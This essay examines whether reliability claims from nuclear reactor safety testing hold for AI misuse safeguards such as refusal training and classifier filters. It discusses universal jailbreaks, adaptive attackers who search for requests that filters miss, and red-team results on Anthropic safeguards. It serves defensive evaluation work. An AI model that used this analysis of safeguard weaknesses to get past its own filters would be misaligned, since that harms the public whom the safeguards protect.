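# Whether reliability claims based on failure per demand hold for AI safeguards under attack

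## Failure on demand, operational profiles and AI safeguards

Probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the usual measure of reliability for a protection system, which is equipment that stands idle until something goes wrong and must then act. Engineers estimate it by testing, and for nuclear reactor shutdown software they have a well-developed method for turning a run of successful tests into a numerical claim. Developers of AI models now operate something similar, a stack of filters and other safeguards that must block requests for help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Suppose such a stack blocks all 5,000 harmful requests it faces in testing. The developer would like to claim that it fails on fewer than one harmful request in a thousand. For reactor software, 5,000 clean tests would support an equivalent claim. Whether they support it for the filters depends on what the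 number means and on the conditions attached to it.

Some model releases already depend heavily on such safeguards. According to the second update of the International AI Safety Report (2025), three leading developers added enhanced safeguards to new models because they could not rule out in their own testing that the models would help someone create a biological weapon.

### Demands on a reactor

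A reactor protection system monitors quantities such as temperature, pressure and neutron flux, and shuts the reactor down ("trips" it) when they leave the safe range. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes the events that can push these quantities out of range, which safety analysts list in advance as "postulated initiating events". Each occurrence of such an event is a demand, the general term for an occasion on which a protective system must act.

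The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands that a system meets in use, and the pfd is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from that profile. The pfd therefore depends on both the system and its surroundings. If the software mishandles only one type of pipe break, and that break makes up one in 2,000 of the plant's demands, the pfd is one in 2,000. If the same break made up one in ten demands, the pfd would be one in ten, even though the software had not changed.

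Some software engineers once resisted this use of probability. A program that has failed on some input will fail again whenever exactly that input recurs, so they held that software fails "systematically" and that talk of its reliability was meaningless. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), recount the answer that prevailed, which was that the probability expresses our ignorance of which inputs cause failure and when they will occur. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, picture all possible inputs as points in a space. The set of inputs on which a component fails is its failure region, and the pfd is the probability that the operational profile gives to that region.

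Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has a computer-based primary protection system and a simpler secondary one that uses only hardware. Engineers call each system a channel and the pair a one-out-of-two system, because it succeeds if either channel acts correctly. The pair fails only on inputs in the joint failure region, where both channels fail. Multiplying the channels' probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) gives the probability of joint failure only if the channels fail independently. CSR's *Diversity*, an overview by the Centre for Software Reliability in London, cites experiments that make independence an unreasonable assumption for software.

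### From clean tests to a number

Suppose the true pfd is q. Each test demand then passes with probability 1 − q and, if the tests are independent, all N of them pass with probability (1 − q)^N. A system with a large q will rarely get through a long run. Bishop and Povyakalo set the chance of getting through equal to a small number α:

(1 − q)^N = α

Solving for q gives q = 1 − α^(1/N), the upper confidence bound on the pfd at confidence level 1 − α. A system with a higher pfd would have less than an α chance of passing all N tests.

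For a claim of one failure in a thousand at 99% confidence, q is 0.001 and α is 0.01, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give a figure of 4,602 demands without failure. In the classical calculation, 0.999^4,602 is 0.01001, which is 1% for practical purposes, though strictly it takes one more test to get below 1%. The figure is exactly right for a Bayesian who starts by treating every value of the pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely, because the probability that the pfd exceeds q after N tests without failure is then (1 − q)^(N+1). The classical calculation gives how often a bad system would pass such a test, while the Bayesian one gives how likely it is that this system is bad. With this many tests and a uniform prior, the two give almost the same result.

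When q is small, N is close to ln(1/α) divided by q, so a claim needs about 3/q clean tests for 95% confidence and 4.6/q for 99%. At the same confidence, a claim with q ten times smaller requires about ten times as many tests. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the results for the levels that matter in industrial safety.

| Claimed pfd | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence |
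|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 460 |
| below 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| below 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |

Sizewell B illustrates the practical difference between two rows of that table. The original requirement for the primary system was a pfd no worse than one in 10,000. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, nuclear experts in the early 1990s could not agree that the evidence about the software (how it was produced and what tests and code analysis had found) justified so strong a claim. A review of the whole plant's safety case, the structured argument that the station was safe enough to operate, then found that one in 1,000 was sufficient, partly because the secondary system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted the revised figure on qualitative evidence.

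Statistical testing came only after that, and Littlewood and Strigini call it an afterthought. The testers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the primary system to support the claim that its probability of failure per demand was no more than one in 1,000. By the formula, 5,000 demands without a failure give 99.3% confidence in that claim. Most of the money went into building a test rig that simulated the reactor well enough, and the statistics added little to the cost.

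The method is still used to support modest claims. *Case Studies in Operation Profile Based Statistical Testing* (Walker, 2024) reports a test at the British operator EDF Energy that demonstrated a pfd better than one in 100 "with high confidence". The test cost roughly £50,000 to £70,000 and took about two years, partly because of the pandemic.

### What the number assumes

The formula needs more than a count of tests. IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electrical and programmable systems, attaches five assumptions to it for systems that face infrequent demands. Bishop and Povyakalo set them out and explain how a reactor protection system can meet them:

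- The test demands have the same distribution as the demands in operation. Testers try to achieve this by giving each type of event a share of the tests in proportion to its expected frequency.
- The tests are independent of one another with respect to the cause of a failure. Operators reset the protection system after every trip, so the software always starts from the same state.
- The testers have an adequate means of detecting any failure. Engineers call this means an oracle, and here it is simple, since every simulated event should end in a trip.
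- There are more than 100 tests. A claim of one in 1,000 needs thousands anyway.
- No test ends in failure. If one does, the engineers correct the software and start the count again from zero.

The distribution of demands is the hardest of these to establish, even for a power station. Engineers estimate it from the plant's risk assessment, which lists what can go wrong and how often. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes research in which Brookhaven National Laboratory took demand scenarios from the existing risk assessment for a US test reactor and ran them through a physics simulator to produce realistic inputs for the safety system. Littlewood and Strigini regard the reactor as a favourable case partly because its demands come far apart in time, which makes it reasonable to treat them as independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

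Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in future use must be identical, not just similar, to the one in the tests. Hardly any real system could meet this requirement if it is taken literally. But their reason for it is sound, because the software could always fail on a single input that never appeared in testing.

### The layers of an AI misuse defence

AI developers also stack several safeguards, called layers. The innermost layer is refusal training, which trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. The next layers are filters, usually separate and smaller AI models known as classifiers. An input filter checks the request before the main model answers, and an output filter checks the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off. Account monitoring is slower. Staff and automated tools search stored traffic for signs of misuse, including misuse spread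 over many requests, and the developer can then ban the account. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), systems that combine a safety-trained model with filters and other monitors are increasingly common, but attackers still succeed against AI safeguards at a high rate.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, has a stack of this kind. Its classifiers screen for requests about offensive cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier triggers, an older and less capable model answers instead. Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days to detect new attacks, including attacks spread across many requests. Anthropic's later description of these safeguards also lists access controls, which limit who may use a capability.

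A jailbreak is an input that makes a safeguarded model give help that its developer wants it to refuse. Many jailbreaks work only for one question or one phrasing. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker who has one can ask many questions without searching for a new jailbreak each time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, concentrates on universal jailbreaks. An adaptive attacker chooses each attempt based on how the system answered earlier ones, for example by rewording a request after a refusal.

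### How well the terms carry over

With these definitions most of the reactor vocabulary has an AI counterpart.

| Term | Reactor protection | AI misuse safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A plant event that requires a trip | One harmful request or attempt |
| Failure | The reactor does not trip | The user gets the forbidden help |
| Operational profile | How often each type of event occurs | How often each harmful request arrives |
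| Failure region | Plant conditions that a channel mishandles | Harmful requests that a layer misses |
| Channel or layer | Primary or secondary system | Refusal training, input filter, output filter |
| One-out-of-two | Either channel can trip the reactor | Either of two layers can block the request |
| Oracle | A check that the trip happened | A judgement on whether the answer was harmful |
| Source of demands | Equipment faults and outside events | People who want the help |

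Some of these pairs need only a small adjustment. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request may fail on one attempt and succeed on another, and the failure region has no sharp edge. Reliability theory describes this with the difficulty function θ(x), the probability that a given layer misses attack x. A failure region with sharp edges is the special case in which θ(x) is always 0 or 1.

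The one-out-of-two row needs more care because a stack may have fewer layers than components. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only the suspicious part, around a tenth, to a more accurate one. The second classifier never examines an exchange that the first has cleared. Both must therefore work to block an attack, whereas either would be enough in a one-out-of-two system, so the pair counts as a single layer in a reliability claim. Account monitoring also departs from the one-out-of-two pattern, because it often acts after the harmful answer has gone out and so can prevent the next failure but not the current one.

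The number of tests is the easiest of the five assumptions in IEC 61508 to meet, because sending thousands of prompts to a filter takes far fewer resources than simulating thousands of reactor accidents. Detecting failures is harder, because someone has to decide how much detail makes an answer dangerous, whereas a reactor either trips or doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues had language models grade each answer against a checklist, and counted it as harmful if it met at least half as many of the criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. A different threshold would have produced a different failure count. The rule about starting again from zero is also more demanding for AI safeguards than for a power station. Littlewood and Strigini report that assessors in the nuclear industry may treat any altered program as a new one, and Anthropic expects to keep changing Fable 5's classifiers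 in response to feedback and experience.

The assumption that demands are independent is even less justified. A reactor protection system returns to its initial state between demands, and the next event does not depend on how the system handled the last one. An adaptive attacker, however, bases each attempt on how the safeguard responded to earlier ones. Resetting the filters after each request would not restore independence, because the attacker would still remember those responses.

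An attack statistic is easily mistaken for a pfd. Cunningham and colleagues had people try to break an earlier version of their filters. In 695,000 queries, these testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, each an attack that drew harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions. The queries were steps in a search, so the resulting rate of 0.019 per thousand measures how often a step found a new vulnerability. Misread as a pfd, it would be some fifty times better than the figure that Sizewell B's software had to meet. Yet when someone who already has one of the 13 attacks makes a request, the chance that the filters fail may be close to one.

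The row of the table that fits worst is the source of the demands. Demands on a reactor's protection software arise from events such as equipment wearing out or the grid losing power. The frequencies of these events have nothing to do with where the software's faults lie, so engineers can estimate the operational profile from the plant and then sample from it. Littlewood and Strigini write that predictions of how people will use a new system often prove wrong, because users exploit its functions in unforeseen ways, and that different users can experience quite different reliabilities from the same program. They had in mind office software and management information systems, whose users do not set out to make the program fail. A person looking for a jailbreak is trying to make the safeguard fail, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it typical for attackers to devise new attacks against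 defences that used to work.

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 hint that test results can depend heavily on who supplies the demands. An external bug bounty, in which outsiders earn rewards for reporting flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a brief first look. That progress fell short of a universal jailbreak, and the company does not say how the two efforts compared in method. Still, the bounty's result was a poor guide to what other testers would achieve.

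Ladkin and Littlewood describe a closely related problem in engineering. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and the safety function routinely fails while that mode is on. Records of normal operation will usually not include this combination, so the failure statistics can look perfect. If the combination occasionally comes up by accident in a new application, the software will occasionally fail. But they add in a footnote that a malicious insider who knows the combination could cause "almost-continual loss of intended function". They leave that case outside the scope of their method.

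## The argument over giving probabilities to deliberate attacks

Ladkin and Littlewood exclude malicious insiders from their method, but Littlewood had written about deliberate attacks on computer systems eleven years earlier. Many security specialists doubted that probabilities made sense for attacks, because attackers act on purpose. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) compared this objection to the older one that probabilities don't apply to software because it fails "systematically", and gave much the same answer.

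### What the attacker intends and what the owner sees

Littlewood and Strigini argue that "deliberate" and "systematic" both describe how a failure comes about, whereas reliability concerns the failures a system's owner observes over time. An attacker may know exactly what they are doing, but the owner does not know who will attack, when or how, and so cannot predict the next successful intrusion. Intrusions are therefore a random process from the owner's position. A simple measure of security would be the average time to the first successful intrusion, like the mean time to failure that engineers quote for hardware. Littlewood and Strigini mean new kinds of intrusion, because attackers may use a hole intensively once they have found it.

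Another objection is that attacks do not repeat. People accept a failure probability for a hardware component because they can imagine testing many copies of it, but nobody can run the same attack on the same organisation a thousand times under the same conditions. Littlewood and Strigini therefore adopt the Bayesian interpretation of probability as "strength of belief". Under this interpretation, someone can give a 10% probability to a break-in next year without needing a long series of identical years. The figure means that they would regard a bet at nine to one against as fair.

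They make only modest claims about how well anyone can estimate such numbers. They put recreational vandalism by large crowds at one extreme. It produces plenty of data and probably allows some extrapolation, since forecasts of mass behaviour such as elections are frequently right. They put one-off attacks by hostile governments at the other extreme, and consider statistical extrapolation "close to impossible" there. An AI developer probably faces both kinds of attack. When large numbers of users try to get round a chatbot's refusals, they leave records that the developer can count, but a well-funded group that wants help with a weapon may appear only once.

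Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities of successful attack are worth using even though they are hard to estimate. Anyone who calls a system "sufficiently secure", they say, has already made some judgement about how likely attacks are to succeed, and a formal argument lets other people check that judgement. Some conclusions also hold for a wide range of values, for example that one design will be more reliable than another over short missions.

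This is a good answer to the view that probability cannot apply to deliberate acts. It leaves open whether attacks behave like the demands on a reactor. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the attack population "is under the control of attackers", but do not examine what happens when attackers change it in response to a defence.

### A reactor method applied to bioterrorism

That question was central to a dispute in the United States a few years later. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment of the risk from 28 biological agents, which was meant to guide spending on defences. It used probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers developed in the 1970s for accidents at nuclear power plants. The analysts drew up an event tree, which sets out the possible steps of an attack, such as choosing a target, choosing an agent and trying to obtain it. Experts gave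 each step a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that scenario, and multiplying the result by the expected harm gives its risk.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review its bioterrorism risk assessment. Richard Denning of Battelle, the contractor for the assessment, told the committee in August 2006 that the step from reactor accidents to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward", according to slides that DHS (2008) later released. The committee came to disagree, and in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) it advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected a list of faults.

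One of these faults was treating terrorists' decisions as random events. The National Research Council held that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Instead of asking experts for a number at the start, analysts should work out what attackers would do from their aims and what they can see of the defences. *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management*, a chapter of the same review, contrasts terrorism with earthquakes. Strengthening buildings does not change the chance of an earthquake, but terrorists who learn that one target is well protected can turn to another.

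In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) also applied the method hypothetically to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as the target and of airliners as the weapon, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker because any particular attack is unlikely beforehand, so a small probability for one scenario among thousands is not in itself an error. The difficulty is that attackers look for scenarios the defender has neglected, and a low risk estimate gives the defender a reason to neglect one.

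### A defence that moves the attack

An example shows how this can mislead a defender. Suppose a terrorist group can attack one of two ports. Analysts who know the group well give an 80% probability to the north port and 20% to the south port. Without guards, an attack would have a 50% chance of succeeding in the north and 40% in the south, so the overall chance of success is 48%. The government can afford one team of guards. Placing the whole team at one port would cut the chance of success there to 10%, while splitting it equally between the ports would cut the chance to 25% at each.

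| Position of the guards | Success in the north | Success in the south | Prediction with the 80/20 split | Result if the group picks the weaker port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the north | 10% | 40% | 16% | 40% |
| All in the south | 50% | 10% | 42% | 50% |
| Half at each port | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

With the analysts' probabilities, the best choice is to guard the north port, which gives an attack only a 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% chance of success. The group then sees the guards and attacks the south port, where its chance is still 40%. The analysts' estimate may have described the group's intentions perfectly when they gave it, but it became wrong because the government acted on it. Guarding the north still helped somewhat, since 40% is better than 48%, but dividing the team would have helped much more.

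The last column follows the first two steps of a model from another chapter of the National Research Council's review, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*. In that model, the defender invests, the attacker observes the investment and chooses the most damaging option, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought. The committee wanted DHS to explore such models in addition to event trees.

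In a reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) objected that such models assume an attacker who always knows which choice will do the most harm. Even the US government cannot always predict the consequences of a biological attack, so terrorists would have to act on the consequences they expect. This is a fair point about forecasting. If the group in the example misjudges the guards and attacks the north port anyway, its chance is 10%. The figures in the last column are therefore upper limits, and the National Research Council acknowledges that its model is very conservative for the defender.

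DHS also replied that the intelligence analysts had already accounted for terrorists' cleverness in their probabilities. This does not answer the objection, because the analysts in the port example could have carefully considered how clever the group was before arriving at 80%, and the figure would still have been wrong once the guards were in place.

Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt gave a better answer in a note that DHS attached to its reply. They agreed that attack probabilities depend on the defences, so they said analysts should estimate them for a stated baseline of defences and again whenever the defences change. In the ports example, analysts would estimate ordinary conditional probabilities, with a separate set for each position of the guards, before the government chose a position. Analysts who expect the group to respond would assign most of the probability to the south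 port when the guards are in the north, and the government would see that dividing the team is better.

The two also polled seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that probabilistic risk assessment and event trees are useful for analyzing terrorism risk, and the other two had reservations about relying on them alone. The specialists may not have known the 2006 assessment, so the poll is evidence about the general approach but provides little evidence about whether DHS had applied it well.

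### What the attacker knows and the defender doesn't

In 2010 Ezell, von Winterfeldt and three co-authors defended assigning probabilities to terrorist attacks in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They argued that conditioning a probability on present knowledge is fundamentally the same for terrorism as for natural hazards and engineered systems. Brown and Cox disputed this in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They argued mainly that attackers act on their own information, so a defender's probabilities can mislead even if the defender's experts are unbiased and well trained.

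In one of their examples, everyone initially believes that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. Either attack would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks or to 200,000 for both. Since B looks more likely to succeed, a conventional analysis predicts with certainty that the attacker will choose B and recommends defending only against B.

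Suppose, however, that the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it won't, in which case the attacker tries A. Defending only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Dividing the defences saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000, because it also saves lives when B won't work and A succeeds. The probability of attack A in this example may be 0, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on how much the attacker can learn about each option. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn has no basis for picking one of these values. Brown and Cox recommend keeping the whole range, which they call an uncertainty set, and choosing the defence with the best worst-case result. Someone attacking an AI safeguard may be able to find out whether an attack works just by sending a request and reading the answer.

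These examples concern the choice of attack, whereas a pfd is the chance of failure once a demand has arrived, so it might seem possible to estimate only the safeguard's weakness and leave the attacker's choices to others. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, divide the problem in roughly this way for an industrial motor controller. They calculate the probability that an attacker who tries to gain the ability to cause harm will succeed, and leave the timing of an attack to intelligence about attackers' intentions. Some critics of DHS's approach would allow a similar division. They reject probabilities for attackers' decisions but still want probabilistic methods for the vulnerability of targets, according to *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk*, a Newswise press release about their paper on models of defenders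 and attackers.

But records of past attacks can also mislead about vulnerability. Brown and Cox show this with another example, an invented record of 2,111 attacks by elite and ordinary attackers.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

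Both kinds of attacker succeed about twice as often with B as with A. Attack A has the higher overall success rate only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who has only the bottom row will therefore conclude that the system is four times as vulnerable to A as to B. If the defender then strengthens the defences against A and all the attackers switch to B, with each kind keeping its previous success rate for B, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29% to 49%. The defender would have expected it to fall to 11%.

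A developer who divides successful jailbreaks by recorded attempts gets a figure like those in the bottom row. That figure depends on the skill and patience of the particular attackers as well as on the safeguard. Brown and Cox point out that attackers who wait until they are confident will succeed more often per attack than those who strike early, even against the same defence.

Ezell and co-author Collins replied in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that the critics' methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have, and that a single counterexample disproves a general claim. Their examples do disprove the general claim that attackers make no fundamental difference. But the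 examples use invented figures, so they cannot show how large the errors are in real assessments, and bioterrorist attacks have been too rare to check those assessments against.

### Three claims about attack probabilities

The dispute is hard to follow because it mixes three separate claims: that a probability can express uncertainty about attackers, that past frequencies are a good guide to that probability, and that the probability stays the same after the defender chooses a defence.

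Almost everyone involved accepts that probability can express uncertainty about deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini argue for this, and Ezell and co-authors assume it. The National Research Council criticised how DHS had used probability theory, but wrote that the theory was suited to the task and that the department needed no alternative. Brown and Cox are the most reluctant. They doubt that a defender can always settle on a single probability, so they work with a set of possible ones.

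Support for basing the probabilities on past frequencies is much weaker. Littlewood and Strigini would use past frequencies for crowds of vandals but not for hostile governments. The National Research Council complained that the 2006 assessment based its probabilities on past events, even though terrorists plan ahead and adjust their tactics. Ezell and von Winterfeldt's baseline combines past data with intelligence and expert judgement. They think experts are better at relative judgements, such as that a radiological attack is more likely than a nuclear one. Brown and Cox also distrust the experts, citing research by Philip Tetlock to argue that expert forecasts of political events and conflicts are slightly less useful than random guesses. Statistical testing of the kind used at Sizewell B needs frequencies to set the mix of test demands.

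Nobody in the dispute argues that attack probabilities stay the same once the defender has acted. Ezell and von Winterfeldt call it "important and necessary" to reassess them. The two sides differ over how to get the new values. Ezell and von Winterfeldt would ask the experts again, the National Research Council would derive the values from a model of the attacker's aims, and Brown and Cox would prepare for a range of them. The standard calculation of a confidence bound on the pfd does not include a reassessment, because it assumes that demands in use will have the same distribution as the demands in the tests. But if a developer releases a safeguard because it blocked nearly all the attacks in the tests, attackers have a good reason to try other kinds.

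## What failure-free tests show when the mix of demands changes

A failure-free test run supports a claim about the mix of demands in the tests. If the mix in use is different, the run still supports a weaker claim, and Bishop and Povyakalo calculate how much weaker. They had protection systems in mind, where the mix may change because the system is moved to a different environment or because engineers misjudged how often some event occurs.

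### A bound for a different mix

Bishop and Povyakalo divide the demands into classes, such as the types of plant event on the safety analysts' list, so that every demand belongs to exactly one class. Testers run n_i tests in class i and N tests altogether, which gives the class a test share of p̂_i = n_i/N. Its operational share, p_i, is the proportion of demands in use that belong to it. Each class has its own unknown probability of failure, q_i, and the pfd of the whole system is the average of these, weighted by the operational shares:

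pfd = p_1q_1 + p_2q_2 + … + p_mq_m

If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all of them is the product of the terms (1 − q_i)^(n_i). As in the basic calculation, we rule out any combination of values of q_i that gives less than an α chance of passing every test. The confidence bound is the highest pfd among the remaining combinations.

With m classes there can be as many as 2^m − 1 candidates for this maximum, so Bishop and Povyakalo simplify. They replace (1 − q)^n with e^(−qn), which is never smaller, so the resulting bound can only be too high. A combination then remains possible if

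n_1q_1 + n_2q_2 + … + n_mq_m ≤ ln(1/α)

The right-hand side works like a budget, and at 95% confidence it is almost exactly 3. Raising the failure probability of a class uses up the budget in proportion to n_i and increases the pfd in proportion to p_i. In the worst case, then, the whole budget goes to the class with the highest ratio of p_i to n_i, which is the class with the fewest tests for the use it gets:

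pfd ≤ max(p_i/n_i) × ln(1/α)

If the worst class has very few tests, the bound can imply a failure probability above 1 for that class, which makes the bound higher than it needs to be. Three tests in the class are enough to avoid this at 95% confidence, and five at 99%.

When the mix in use matches the tests, p_i/n_i equals 1/N for every class and the bound is ln(1/α)/N, the ordinary result. For any other mix, writing n_i as p̂_iN turns the bound into S × ln(1/α)/N, where

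S = max(p_i/p̂_i)

Bishop and Povyakalo call S the scale factor. It is the largest ratio of any class's share of demands in the new mix to its share in the tests, and it does not depend on the confidence level. The shares in each mix add up to one, so any change of mix makes at least one class more common than it was in the tests, which makes S greater than 1. A new mix may make the system more reliable by moving demands away from its faults, but the tests cannot show this, and the bound gets worse anyway. N tests with the old mix support the same claim as N/S tests with the new one.

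### Six tests out of 3,000

Their worked example has five classes of demand, with 234, 540, 6, 720 and 1,500 tests. None of the 3,000 tests produced a failure. The third class has only six tests because engineers expect it to make up 0.2% of demands. If the engineers are right, the 95% confidence bound is 0.9985 × 10^-3, or just under one failure in 1,000 demands.

Suppose, however, that ten percentage points of demand move from the largest class to the third. The third class's share rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, so S is 51 and the approximate bound is 50.9 × 10^-3. The exact bound is 40.1 × 10^-3, or about one failure in 25 demands. The claim is 40 times weaker, although the software is the same and nine-tenths of the demands fall in the classes the engineers expected. By the N/S reading, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 59.

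Six failure-free tests are weak evidence of reliability on a class of demands. A component that fails on 39% of the demands in a class still has a 5% chance of passing all six. While the class makes up 0.2% of demands, a 39% failure rate adds less than 0.001 to the probability of failure on demand (pfd), so there is no need to rule it out. If the class grows to 10.2% of demands, the same failure rate adds 0.04.

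The bound is most sensitive to errors in the estimated frequency of rare classes of demand. If engineers estimate that a class makes up one demand in a million, but the true figure could be one in 10,000, the bound could rise by a factor of 100.

Bishop and Povyakalo's remedy is to run extra tests in the classes that have few. If a class's share of demands may be wrong by ten percentage points, it needs extra tests equal to 10% of the original total, which is 300 here. Adding 300 tests to the third class alone lowers the worst case to about 2.3 × 10^-3, and the first class, with 234 tests, then becomes the weak point. Adding 300 to every class takes 1,500 extra tests, half the size of the original run, and preserves the original bound for any mix in which no class gains more than ten percentage points.

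When the uncertain classes are all very rare, a rule that needs fewer tests is to give each of them at least five. For 50 such classes this adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed to claim, with 99% confidence, no more than one failure per 1,000 demands. But five tests in 4,600 are only enough for a class that makes up about 0.1% of demands or less. A power station needs few extra tests because its engineers can say roughly how wrong their estimates of each class's share might be.

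### When an attacker chooses the mix

Bishop and Povyakalo do not consider attackers, but their bound extends easily to an attacker who controls the whole mix of demands. The figures for that case are not theirs. If the attacker puts every demand in class i, then p_i is 1, the other shares are 0, and the exact bound becomes 1 − α^(1/n_i). This is the basic formula applied only to the tests in that class.

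| Class | Clean tests | 95% bound if every demand falls in this class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 12.7 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 540 | 5.5 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 6 | 393 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 720 | 4.2 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 2.0 in 1,000 |
| A class without tests | 0 | 1,000 in 1,000 |

Even the best-tested class does not support the original claim of one in 1,000. The bound is about 0.39 in the third class and 1 in a class without tests, where no failure rate can be ruled out. These bounds are the highest failure rates the tests leave open, not predictions. The component may handle the third class perfectly, but six tests are too few to show it.

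A developer who expects this can divide the tests equally among the five classes. With 600 clean tests in each, the bound is 5 in 1,000 whatever mix the attacker picks. The same reasoning favoured dividing the guards equally between the two ports. To keep the claim at one in 1,000 for every mix, the developer needs about 3,000 clean tests in each class, or 15,000 altogether. Running that many tests is probably feasible for an AI filter, so the developer can still support the claim if the attacker can only choose among a short list of known classes.

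### Attacks outside the list and inside a class

Real attackers can make kinds of requests that are not on the list. A developer might sort harmful requests by subject, language and style of disguise, and test every combination. If an attacker then invents a new kind of disguise, it forms a class with no tests, and the upper bound on the probability of failure for that class is 1. Safety analysts can list the events that threaten a reactor because physics and the plant's design limit what can happen, but there is no comparable limit on the ways to phrase a request.

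Attackers can also search within a class for requests that the filter misses. The failure probability q_i of a class is an average over its requests, so it stays the same only if the mix of those requests does. Suppose a filter misses one in 10,000 of the requests that testers would write for some class. There is a 74% chance that a run of 3,000 tests includes none of the requests it misses, and the resulting claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 is true for the testers' requests. But if an attacker finds a request that works and keeps sending it, the failure probability may be close to 1.

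Bishop noticed this gap in 2002 in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*. He used the segments of a program's code as classes and assumed that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its segment runs. He conceded that this assumption was "open to challenge", because failures also become more frequent if a larger share of the values reaching a segment trigger the fault. Assuming that this share does not rise is reasonable for a program whose users want it to work, but an attacker looks for the values that trigger the fault.

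Smaller classes would not solve the problem. An attacker could still gain by searching within a class unless the component handled every request in it the same way. Classes that small would be so numerous that nearly all of them would have no tests.

A developer can sometimes argue from stress tests that the pfd in use will be no higher than in the tests, because testers try harder than real users do. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, give two conditions for this argument to be valid. Testers must give extra weight to the types of demand on which the system fails most often, and within each type they must keep the mix that the system will meet in use. Because testers may be mistaken about which types are hard, Salako and colleagues give the argument some probability of being wrong. For ordinary users of a chatbot, it could well be right. Against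 a determined attacker, both conditions are doubtful, because the attacker's search changes the mix within a type and the hardest type may be one that no tester has thought of.

Reliability methods made for machine learning have the same limit. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) adapts the pfd to classifiers as the chance of misclassifying an input drawn at random from the operational profile. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a guarantee for filters that consist of a language model with written instructions. The method uses calibration examples to certify, at a chosen confidence, that a measure of the filter's errors is below a set threshold. Such guarantees are "distribution-free", meaning that the distribution of the examples need not be known in advance, but the demands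 in use must still follow the same distribution as the calibration examples.

### When one result depends on the last

All the bounds so far assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what an assessor can claim without being sure of this. Their model has two parameters, the pfd x and the probability λ that the next demand after a failure also fails. If λ equals x, the results are independent. If λ is larger, failures tend to come in clusters, and so do successes. The chance of passing n tests is

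(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1)

This reduces to (1 − x)^n when λ equals x. When λ is 1, it is 1 − x for any number of tests, because the first result determines all the others. A system with a pfd of one in 1,000 would then have a 99.9% chance of passing 5,000 tests, the same as its chance of passing one. Something similar could happen to an AI filter if its testers produced 5,000 requests by rewording a few dozen. The filter would tend to catch all the versions of a request or miss them all, so the evidence would be closer to that from a few dozen tests than from 5,000.

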